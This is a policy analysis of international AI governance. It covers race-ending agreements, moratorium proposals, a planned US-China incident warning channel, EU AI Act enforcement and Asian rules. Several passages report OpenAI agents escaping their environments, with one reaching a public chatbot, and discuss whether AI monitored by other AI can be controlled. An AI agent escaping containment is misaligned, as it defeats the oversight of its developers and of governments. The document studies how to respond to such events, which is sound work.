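A joint laboratory ends the race only if its members also stop or strictly limit their own frontier projects. Otherwise it adds another competitor, which usually makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong's model. An agreement to create a joint laboratory therefore also needs to limit training by everyone else.

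If a joint laboratory replaced its competitors, whoever controlled it would have more power than any AI company has now. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the AI Futures Project therefore prefers several companies in several countries to reach similar levels of AI capability. Scher and colleagues object instead that nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence with human values, and that a joint laboratory would not know either. They would consider a globally monitored project later, as one of the conditions for ending a halt.

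Governments could pool only their safety research, which would require the leader to give up much less. IDAIS proposed international funds for research on AI safety and on ways to verify developers' claims. The funds would leave the competition in place, and in the formal models, some safety advances could even encourage developers to go faster. But better verification methods would be useful for almost any of the stricter agreements.

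### Stopping the development of more capable AI

In MIRI's full proposal, Scher and colleagues pair compute limits with a ban on research that makes general AI more capable, because better methods would gradually defeat the limits. They would allow specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, and the continued use of today's models. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, which would make the ban easier to check.

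Almost every country would have to join the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. They acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaks during inspections. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. If the treaty held, it would remove the reward for building first.

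The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would end it only after certain conditions were met, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be long enough. Astral Codex Ten argues that waiting too long is also dangerous. The nuclear treaties START and New START together lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A longer halt would also give a country that secretly kept 1.5% of its chips more time to use them. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

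The two groups disagree mainly about whether AI at the level of the best human experts can safely help to solve alignment. Plan A depends on this AI helping safely while it is confined to guarded data centres and monitored by other AI systems. Scher and colleagues think early systems of this kind may be neither trustworthy nor controllable, and call relying on them an "irresponsible gamble". Plan A stops too late if they are right, but if they are wrong, the halt they propose may last longer than necessary and collapse before anyone has used the time well.

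Critics also fear that a government could use the treaty's powers to track chips and researchers for repression. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, and that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear research. Their reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is near, because anyone else will see the new powers as a definite drawback, accepted to prevent a speculative danger.

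A government can start with modest talks and decide on a strict treaty later. MIRI's draft includes a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States and China write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify a later agreement. But if Scher and colleagues are right that monitoring will get harder as chips spread, each year spent on the early stages makes the final stage more difficult.

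### Comparing the agreements

| Agreement | Cost to the leader | Cost to the follower | Reason to race that it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test methods | Reveals some of its methods | Very small | Doubt that the rival takes the danger seriously |
| Incident warnings | Reveals new kinds of accident first, and perhaps hidden models | Reveals its own accidents | Fear that an accident was an attack |
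| Red lines | May have to give up systems it already has | Cannot build some systems it wants | Need to match a rival's most dangerous systems |
| Conditions before release | Delayed revenue | Delayed revenue, and perhaps no open weights | Reward for releasing first |
| Training limit | Cannot extend its lead, and may lose it | Inspections, and perhaps no chance to catch up | Reward for building first |
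| Joint laboratory | Its lead and sole control of its methods | Its independent programme | Reward for building first, if national projects stop |
| Moratorium | The benefits of its lead and of better AI | The chance to overtake, and the benefits of better AI | Reward for building first, while the halt lasts |

### What a follower six months behind would accept

Suppose the leader has a new model ready, and the follower is six months behind. The leader proposes that neither side release such a model until independent experts approve its safety case, which takes nine months. Meanwhile, the leader uses its model internally and does research 50% faster. If the leader released the model, the follower could distill it and progress 25% faster. The table shows the gap after nine months, in months of progress at normal speed.

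| Agreement | Gap after nine months |
|---|---|
| None | 8.25 months |
| Limit on release only | 10.5 months |
| Same limit on release and internal use | 6 months |
| Training freeze for both sides | 6 months |
| Common ceiling at the leader's present level | None |

The follower has good reason to reject a limit on release alone. The leader would still benefit from using its new model internally, while the follower could no longer learn from it. Extending the limit to internal use would fix this, but the follower would then need a way to check what the leader does inside its own data centres.

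The leader might next offer a training limit. A freeze would stop the gap from growing but keep the follower behind for as long as the agreement lasted. A common ceiling would let the follower catch up. Plan A is closer to a common ceiling. MIRI's treaty is closer to a freeze, because both sides could keep using models they had already trained but could not train new ones of the same size.

The difference affects whether the follower would keep its word. Suppose it would have a 60% chance of overtaking the leader if it broke the agreement and the leader did not respond. With the winner-takes-all payoffs of Roussel and colleagues (1 for a safe victory, −C for a catastrophe) and their 15% risk, breaking it would be worth

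0.6 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

If a freeze left the follower a 20% chance of an eventual safe victory, keeping to it would be worth 0.2 to the follower. The follower would keep its word only if C were above 3.4, that is, if it considered a catastrophe more than 3.4 times as bad as a safe victory is good. At lower values of C, the leader would pause and the follower would race, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A common ceiling that gave both sides an even chance would be worth 0.5 to the follower, which would keep its word if C were above 0.1.

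The leader, by contrast, would willingly keep to a freeze that preserved its 80% chance of winning, but a common ceiling would lower that chance to 50%. If breaking the ceiling early would raise it to 90%, the leader would comply only if C were above 2.0. So when both governments put C between 2.0 and 3.4, the common ceiling is the only one of the two training limits they would both keep. The leader would have to give up its advantage to get a lasting agreement.

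## Building a warning channel between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to create an incident channel, a line by which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents or misuse, but they have not agreed to limit what either may train or release. Their officials first met to discuss the risks of AI in May 2024, and the two governments promised the channel, in a single sentence, 28 months later.

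### From Geneva to New York

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a senior director of the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. On this account, the talks lacked technical expertise, and neither government sent an institution that both understood frontier models and had authority over them. People sometimes remember the talks differently, as a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls.

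Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi made their Lima statement on nuclear weapons. After President Trump took office in January 2025, however, the two governments never scheduled the second round of the dialogue, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The State Department envoy's position also ended with the change of administration. A permanent office with its own staff would have been more likely to outlast an election.

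Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Washington issued no matching statement at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The talks took about 18 weeks to begin.

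Separate announcements also let each side describe a different agreement. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two accounts of the whole summit and concluded that Washington had advertised deals while Beijing had advertised a doctrine. Such ambiguity may help two leaders end a summit well, but it would be dangerous in a warning system, where officials have to know whether the agreement covers an event.

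On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. Greer said that export controls on chips, which Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen, were excluded. This meant that the proposal did not have to wait for the two countries to settle their hardest dispute.

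China's commerce ministry later called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators are convenient hosts for these talks because they had already held seven rounds of consultations and Bessent has the president's confidence. But Asia Society points out that the Treasury has little experience with AI and that Bessent's staff is small. A quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

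### Comparing the two announcements

Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the channel in Washington that week. This time both governments published their terms. The American terms are in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese terms are in a statement from the State Council, China's cabinet. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, which are nearly identical.

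| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries established it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

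*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the State Council did not use the term in its English text. The difference probably does not change the channel's scope, because the American term covers all AI, but an official who did not know this could think the channel was only for systems far beyond human ability. A session in October would have satisfied the American wording on timing but not the Chinese.

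Neither government claimed that the channel already existed, and both left out the more important details. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. Two days after the State Council's statement, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported Beijing's public support for the dialogue, which was supposed to settle these details.

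### What the Shenzhen meeting added

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two governments were still setting up the dialogue and that the leaders' next meeting would advance it (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). The dialogue is also meant to cover model testing, so it would be broader than a warning channel.

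Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump's opening remarks covered oil shipments, Iran's nuclear programme, trade and American farmers (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump later told NBC that he and Xi had also discussed super intelligence and thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails". *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

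The guardrails are therefore only Trump's description of a conversation, and they give neither government anything specific to do. He may have meant the incident channel, the understanding on military AI that Bessent described the next day, or rules that nobody has written yet. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that a three-way meeting with President Putin in Shenzhen produced a declaration on global security but no new agreement on advanced technology. None of these accounts mentions new terms for the channel.

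It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. The two governments could count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, though it lasted only an hour and also covered trade and Iran, which left little time for procedures. The Reuters report of Bessent's interview on 20 November, carried by AsiaOne, mentions no separate meeting of AI officials. Trump and Xi should meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives their officials a deadline for having something ready.

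### What earlier hotlines teach

Some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was a teletype link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments opened a direct link in August 1963. They chose typed messages over speech because text is harder to misunderstand. Operators tested the link every hour.

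The link proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the link to tell Moscow why he had sent them. The Soviet Union could see the aircraft but could not otherwise have known their purpose. An AI channel would be most useful in a similar situation, when one side can detect an event but cannot tell whether it is an accident or an attack.

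A link needs rules about when to use it. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The word "unexplained" meant that a government could not wait until it understood what had happened. In 1988, the two countries opened risk reduction centres staffed around the clock. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use the same centres for warnings about cyber incidents, so an AI channel could borrow much of their procedure.

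The United States has had less success with China. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island, and for hours Chinese officials did not take the US ambassador's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry declined and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

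These two failures probably had different causes. In 2001, officials may not have had permission to speak before their leaders had settled on a position. Giving a duty officer standing authority to acknowledge messages would help with that. In 2023, the Chinese government decided not to talk, which no equipment can prevent. An agreement could make refusing to talk less tempting by stating that an acknowledgement confirms only that a message has arrived, so a government can reply without seeming to accept the other side's account.

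### What a working channel needs

Officials have announced almost none of the rules for how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. It adds that officials have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The middle column of the table gives one possible set of rules.

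| Requirement | A possible rule | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | A frontier model escapes control, or someone misuses it, in a way that affects or could affect systems abroad | Only the words "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" |
| Threshold | A routine notice for an escape, and an urgent alert if the model reaches foreign systems | Bessent's phrase about national security events, which is not in either government's announcement |
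| Named offices | One office in each government, staffed day and night | Nothing |
| Time limit | 12 hours for a notice, two for an urgent alert | Bessent's wish for "prompt" warnings, with no number |
| Protection of secrets | A fixed form that leaves out the model's design and training | Nothing |
| Duty to respond | An acknowledgement within an hour and an answer within a day | Nothing |

Bessent's phrase "its models" leaves an important case unclear. Suppose a gang in a third country downloads Z.ai's GLM-5.2, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack an American hospital. The model is Chinese, but Z.ai and the Chinese government may not know about the attack. Whichever government learns of an incident should therefore have a duty to report it, wherever the developer is based. The United States could then use the channel to ask China for help, for example in finding out how the gang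 had altered the model.

If the threshold for sending a warning is very high, neither country will use the channel until a disaster has already crossed a border, but if it is very low, duty officers will receive so many harmless notices that they may miss an important one. Having two levels of message eases this problem because only the urgent ones need to wake anyone up.

A government will also hesitate to report an accident if the report could help its rival. To protect itself, the recipient needs to know which outside systems the model reached, when, from which network addresses, and whether the developer has stopped it. The warning can leave out how the developer trained the model and which experiment went wrong, because the recipient doesn't need those details. The two governments could also promise not to publish each other's warnings, because officials will be slow to send a warning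 if they expect the other government to make it public.

### Following one escape through the channel

An OpenAI agent escaped in September and reached a public chatbot through an ordinary network service, on the same Sunday that Bessent made his proposal in Manhattan. Under the rules in the table, the response might have gone as follows.

| Hours after discovery | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | OpenAI stops the model and preserves its logs |
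| 4 | OpenAI tells the American duty office what the agent reached and whether it copied its own parameters |
| 12 | The American office sends Beijing a routine notice with the times and network addresses |
| 13 | The Chinese office acknowledges the notice |
| 37 | The Chinese office reports whether it found related traffic, and asks any questions |
| When OpenAI has closed the route | The American office sends a final notice with a general description of the fault |

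The first report would have to come from OpenAI, since the government had no independent view of the experiment. According to Asia Society, an executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give agencies up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release, mainly to test their cyber capabilities. But participation is voluntary, and a research model that nobody plans to release might never be shared this way. The United States could not send a warning within 12 hours if the developer took a month to tell the government. OpenAI revealed its first pause in training 29 days after it discovered the July escape.

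The American office would then have had to decide whether the escape was serious enough to report. Under Bessent's proposal, it might well have concluded that some queries to a chatbot were not a national security event, and Beijing would have heard nothing. Yet the same fault could have let a more capable model attack foreign networks. This is the main argument for a lower level of notice that covers escapes as well as damage.

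With the notice, Chinese network operators could search for traffic from the listed addresses. Chinese developers could check their own test environments for the same fault, which may be common because most networks include the service involved. If a Chinese company had received strange queries, officials would know whom to ask about them before treating them as espionage. But the channel would not let China inspect OpenAI's computers or order OpenAI to stop. China would also have only OpenAI's word, passed on by the American government, that the agent had done nothing else.

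The notice could say only that OpenAI had contained the agent and leave out the company's 11-day pause, which Chinese developers might use to catch up.

### How much a warning is worth

A more serious escape shows what the recipient gains. Suppose an American model breaks into a Chinese company's network, and Chinese officials think it equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate attack. Let w be the probability that the United States sends a warning in time if the event is an accident, and f the probability that it sends a false one to disguise an attack. After a warning, the probability that the event is an attack is

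f / (f + w).

If no warning arrives, it is

(1 − f) / ((1 − f) + (1 − w)).

The table shows the results for three invented sets of numbers.

| Situation | w | f | Chance of an attack after a warning | Chance of an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt reports, some deception | 90% | 30% | 25% | 88% |
| Slow reports, some deception | 40% | 30% | 43% | 54% |
| Prompt reports, routine deception | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

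A warning halves the suspicion of an attack if reports are prompt and mostly honest, but changes little if they are slow. A domestic rule that makes developers report quickly may therefore improve the channel more than a better connection to Beijing would. If each side routinely lies, the channel conveys no information.

The first row also shows the danger that, once a channel works well, silence will look suspicious. If OpenAI had not yet noticed an escape, the American office would have nothing to send, and Chinese officials might take its silence as evidence of an attack. The channel must therefore let the recipient ask about an event it has detected, and let the other side reply "we don't know yet" within the time limit.

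### Whether the channel can become more than a promise

One reason to expect little from a warning channel is that both governments divide responsibility for AI among several agencies. Asia Society argues that in both countries the people who understand frontier models are not the ones with authority. In the United States, CAISI has the most experience of testing models but cannot regulate anyone. In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The National Cyber Director's office and the National Security Agency have more power, but they concentrate on cyber operations and intelligence. China divides the work among at least eight regulators, ministries and security bodies, none of them clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier models.

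This objection applies more strongly to detailed talks on testing than to a warning channel. To compare safety tests, two governments need experts who can negotiate and leaders who will act on what the experts agree on. A duty office needs only a list of people to call, permission to send a notice, and someone who can judge how serious an incident is. Asia Society itself expects that one to two years of talks could produce technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, beginning with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology.

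Mistrust could limit what each side is willing to send. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, reports that Bessent again warned against letting China win the AI race shortly before he proposed the alerts. In May he had also spoken of putting American values into AI models and spreading them around the world. According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, supports exchanging incident reports but says China would not accept a passive role in a risk framework that the United States alone had defined. Giving both countries identical duties and having them write the form together would partly meet her objection.

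Trump's dislike of regulation may be the most practical obstacle. On the day he met Xi, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). An alert between governments does not regulate companies, but the American office can pass on only what developers tell it, and legally requiring them to report accidents within hours would be regulation. Voluntary promises might be enough for the largest developers, but Anthropic's June promise to report serious bypasses of its safeguards does not clearly cover escapes during its own research.

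Others see the channel as a basis for further cooperation. The Washington summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the working groups it created because they could keep disputes from escalating. Fudan University considers the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and thinks a focus on non-state actors gives the two governments a threat they can discuss without accusing each other. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic but warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She recommends that the two countries communicate about incidents and hold exercises in which both work through the same scenario.

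The history since 2024 gives some support to both views. The Geneva talks preceded a real but narrow statement on nuclear weapons, and then the dialogue stopped for two years. The new channel has the backing of both presidents and a published promise from each government, which the follow-up rounds to Geneva never had. Neither government has yet publicly named an office for it.

Officials could change that before Miami without settling any of the larger disputes. They could name the two offices, agree on a one-page form and begin a weekly test. If either government failed to answer a test, the other would notice and could ask why, rather than discovering the failure while an uncontrolled model was running on its networks.

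## Finding a role for the EU and Asian states beyond China

The United States can warn China only about what American developers choose to tell the US government, but EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Other governments can also offer the European market, parts of the chip supply chain, independent testing bodies and, in Singapore, a neutral place to meet, all of which an agreement between only the United States and China would lack.

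Neither the EU nor any Asian state other than China is likely to win the AI race. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. The influence of the EU and other Asian states therefore depends on what the United States and China need from them.

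### What EU law asks of a frontier developer

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers that offer such a model in the EU must document how they built it, inform the companies that build products on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm across the whole EU market, must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing open weights exempts a developer from some of the ordinary duties but not from the additional duties for systemic risk.

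The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 50 times this threshold and Kimi K2 Thinking used less than half of it, although the two models scored almost the same. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it first has to notice how capable the model is.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Under its safety chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, usually with help from outside evaluators, and sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code,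 xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company that stays out must comply with the code's three chapters in some other way.

Once the AI Office has the developer's report, the developer can release the model without waiting for approval. The IDAIS proposal from Venice was stricter, because it let governments require approval before release.

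### What the AI Office can enforce

In the first year of the EU's rules on general-purpose models, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

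The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. On 11 September, after the accidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

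The Commission has more legal power than technical capacity. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It also depends heavily on what developers tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of July's attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three European nonprofits ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules, but the weakness it describes is real, because a regulator that cannot run the tests itself can punish a missing report more easily than a wrong one.

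The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months to December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, now start in August 2028. These delays do not affect the duties for general-purpose models, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

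### Whether the rules raise safety or keep products out

EU rules can make a model safer everywhere if the developer would rather build one version than two. A company that trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons has little reason to remove that training for American customers. The same goes for protecting the model's parameters from theft. But a company can easily launch in the United States in March and in Europe in May, so the EU is more likely to spread its safety methods than to slow the race.

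Companies can also keep a product out of the EU. In 2024, Meta withheld its image-interpreting Llama models from the EU, and Apple delayed several AI features there. Both blamed European rules, though mainly those on data protection and competition. Withholding a model protects Europeans from only some of its dangers. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can still attack a computer in Lyon, and the computer's owner may be unable to use the model for defence, as European banks found with Mythos.

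Some developers want to write more of the rules themselves. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could keep up with the technology and avoid a "race to the bottom", according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026). Engineers at these companies probably know more about testing than EU officials do. But the leading companies would tend to choose standards they already meet, so a government would still have to decide whether the standards were strict enough.

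### Four Asian approaches

Of the four Asian states below, only South Korea has a binding safety law aimed at the largest models, and the law's penalties are small.

| Place | Main rule | What a frontier developer must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ training operations, assess and reduce risks, monitor for accidents and report the results to the science ministry | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |
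| Japan | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since 1 September 2025 | Cooperate with government policy and investigations | None |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks for generative AI (2024) and AI agents (January 2026) | Nothing specific to frontier models | None |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Nothing before release, though separate rules require labels on AI-generated content | None under the guidelines |

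The Korean threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would come under the EU's stricter duties but not the Korean ones. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in South Korea, which gives the ministry someone to question. But a fine of $20,000 would not deter a developer that expected to earn millions by releasing a week earlier.

Under its AI law, Japan's government relies on guidance and publicity. It can investigate a harmful use of AI and advise the company to change its behaviour, but cannot fine the company for ignoring the advice. The law's main purpose is to promote AI, which Japanese businesses have adopted slowly.

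In March 2024, India's technology ministry briefly took a stricter approach, telling platforms to get government permission before offering untested AI models to the public. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. The episode shows how quickly a government can abandon a restriction on releasing AI models when its own companies think the rule will hold them back.

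Some of these states are trying to influence rules through technical standards instead. On 11 June 2026, the standards bodies of South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada signed a pact to gain a greater role in shaping AI regulation, as Jhoo (2026) reported in The Korea Times. Standards are voluntary, but a later law can require companies to follow them, and countries can more easily adopt the same test if their engineers have already agreed on how to run it.

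### Comparing the forums

Governments have plenty of places to discuss AI, but none of the main forums can inspect a developer or stop a release.

| Forum | Members | Powers | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments that the host invites, including the United States and China | Voluntary statements | New Delhi statement, February 2026; Geneva should host the next summit in 2027 |
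| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7, with support from other countries | A voluntary code, and a questionnaire that companies answer in public | Revised questionnaire, May 2026 |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Testing bodies from nine countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and from the EU | Joint tests, with no power to demand access | New name, December 2025 |
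| Singapore Consensus | More than 100 experts from 11 countries | Research priorities | Report, May 2025 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reports, without policy recommendations | First report, July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Discussion | First session, July 2026; second due in New York in May 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 founding signatories, including China and Russia | Cooperation under a treaty, with no announced power to inspect | Founding agreement, July 2026 |

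The AI summits have attracted more countries as their promises have become weaker. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments and companies backed a plan to test frontier models before and after release, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to identify the levels of risk that would be unacceptable without safeguards, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration. In New Delhi, the United States and China joined dozens of other countries in a call for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI. The call contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and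 robust' AI statement*.

The Hiroshima process has a similar problem. Japan launched it as chair of the G7 in 2023, and companies that take part publish their answers to a questionnaire about how they manage risk. Customers and journalists can compare these answers, which makes a false one embarrassing. But Tanner and colleagues found that G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts of their June 2026 summit in Évian, only weeks after officials had revised the questionnaire.

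The testing network has more practical value. It grew out of the Seoul summit, where leaders of ten countries and the EU committed to cooperate on the science of AI safety (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). Its members have run the same tests on the same models in different languages and have tested AI agents together. These joint tests show whether two laboratories would reach the same conclusion, which governments need to know before they can accept each other's results. The members removed "safety" from the network's name in December 2025. China is not a member, so Chinese developers have little reason to accept the network's findings.

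Singapore has had more success in bringing the two sides together, by limiting the subject to research. The Singapore Consensus followed a conference in April 2025, two months after governments had split at the Paris summit. The experts agreed on research to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after deployment (The Decoder, *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*; Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). Chinese and American researchers could sign the document because it required no concessions from their governments, which also means that it does not restrain any developer.

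The main benefit of the UN's work so far is shared evidence. The scientific panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Its chairs made no recommendations because they feared this would politicise the evidence. In the UN's consultations for the Global Dialogue, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

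China is meanwhile building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will have its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Fudan University (2026) lists at least seven more signatories on 31 July, among them Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought WAICO was mostly for show and had no clear commitments. It could become more substantial, since a treaty organisation with a permanent staff can take on new tasks more easily than an annual summit. But no Western country had joined by July, so a WAICO safety standard would cover few of the leading developers.

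### What the middle powers propose

On 21 September 2026, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, published a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They ask companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

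The appeal leaves open who would make the tests mandatory and what would happen to a model that failed. Its signatories also control less than their number suggests. Only eight of the EU's 27 members signed, including Germany and the Netherlands, home of ASML. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Neither did South Korea. Singapore's prime minister signed, although Singapore has no law of the kind the appeal describes.

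Canada has proposed the most definite institution, a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. The FSB's members include financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. It can't make law, but its members agree on standards, apply them at home and review one another's progress. A similar board for AI could start work without a treaty, though any member could ignore it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an AI safety organisation with his foreign counterparts in September, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026). *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that on 3 December he was still calling for a board to be set up quickly.

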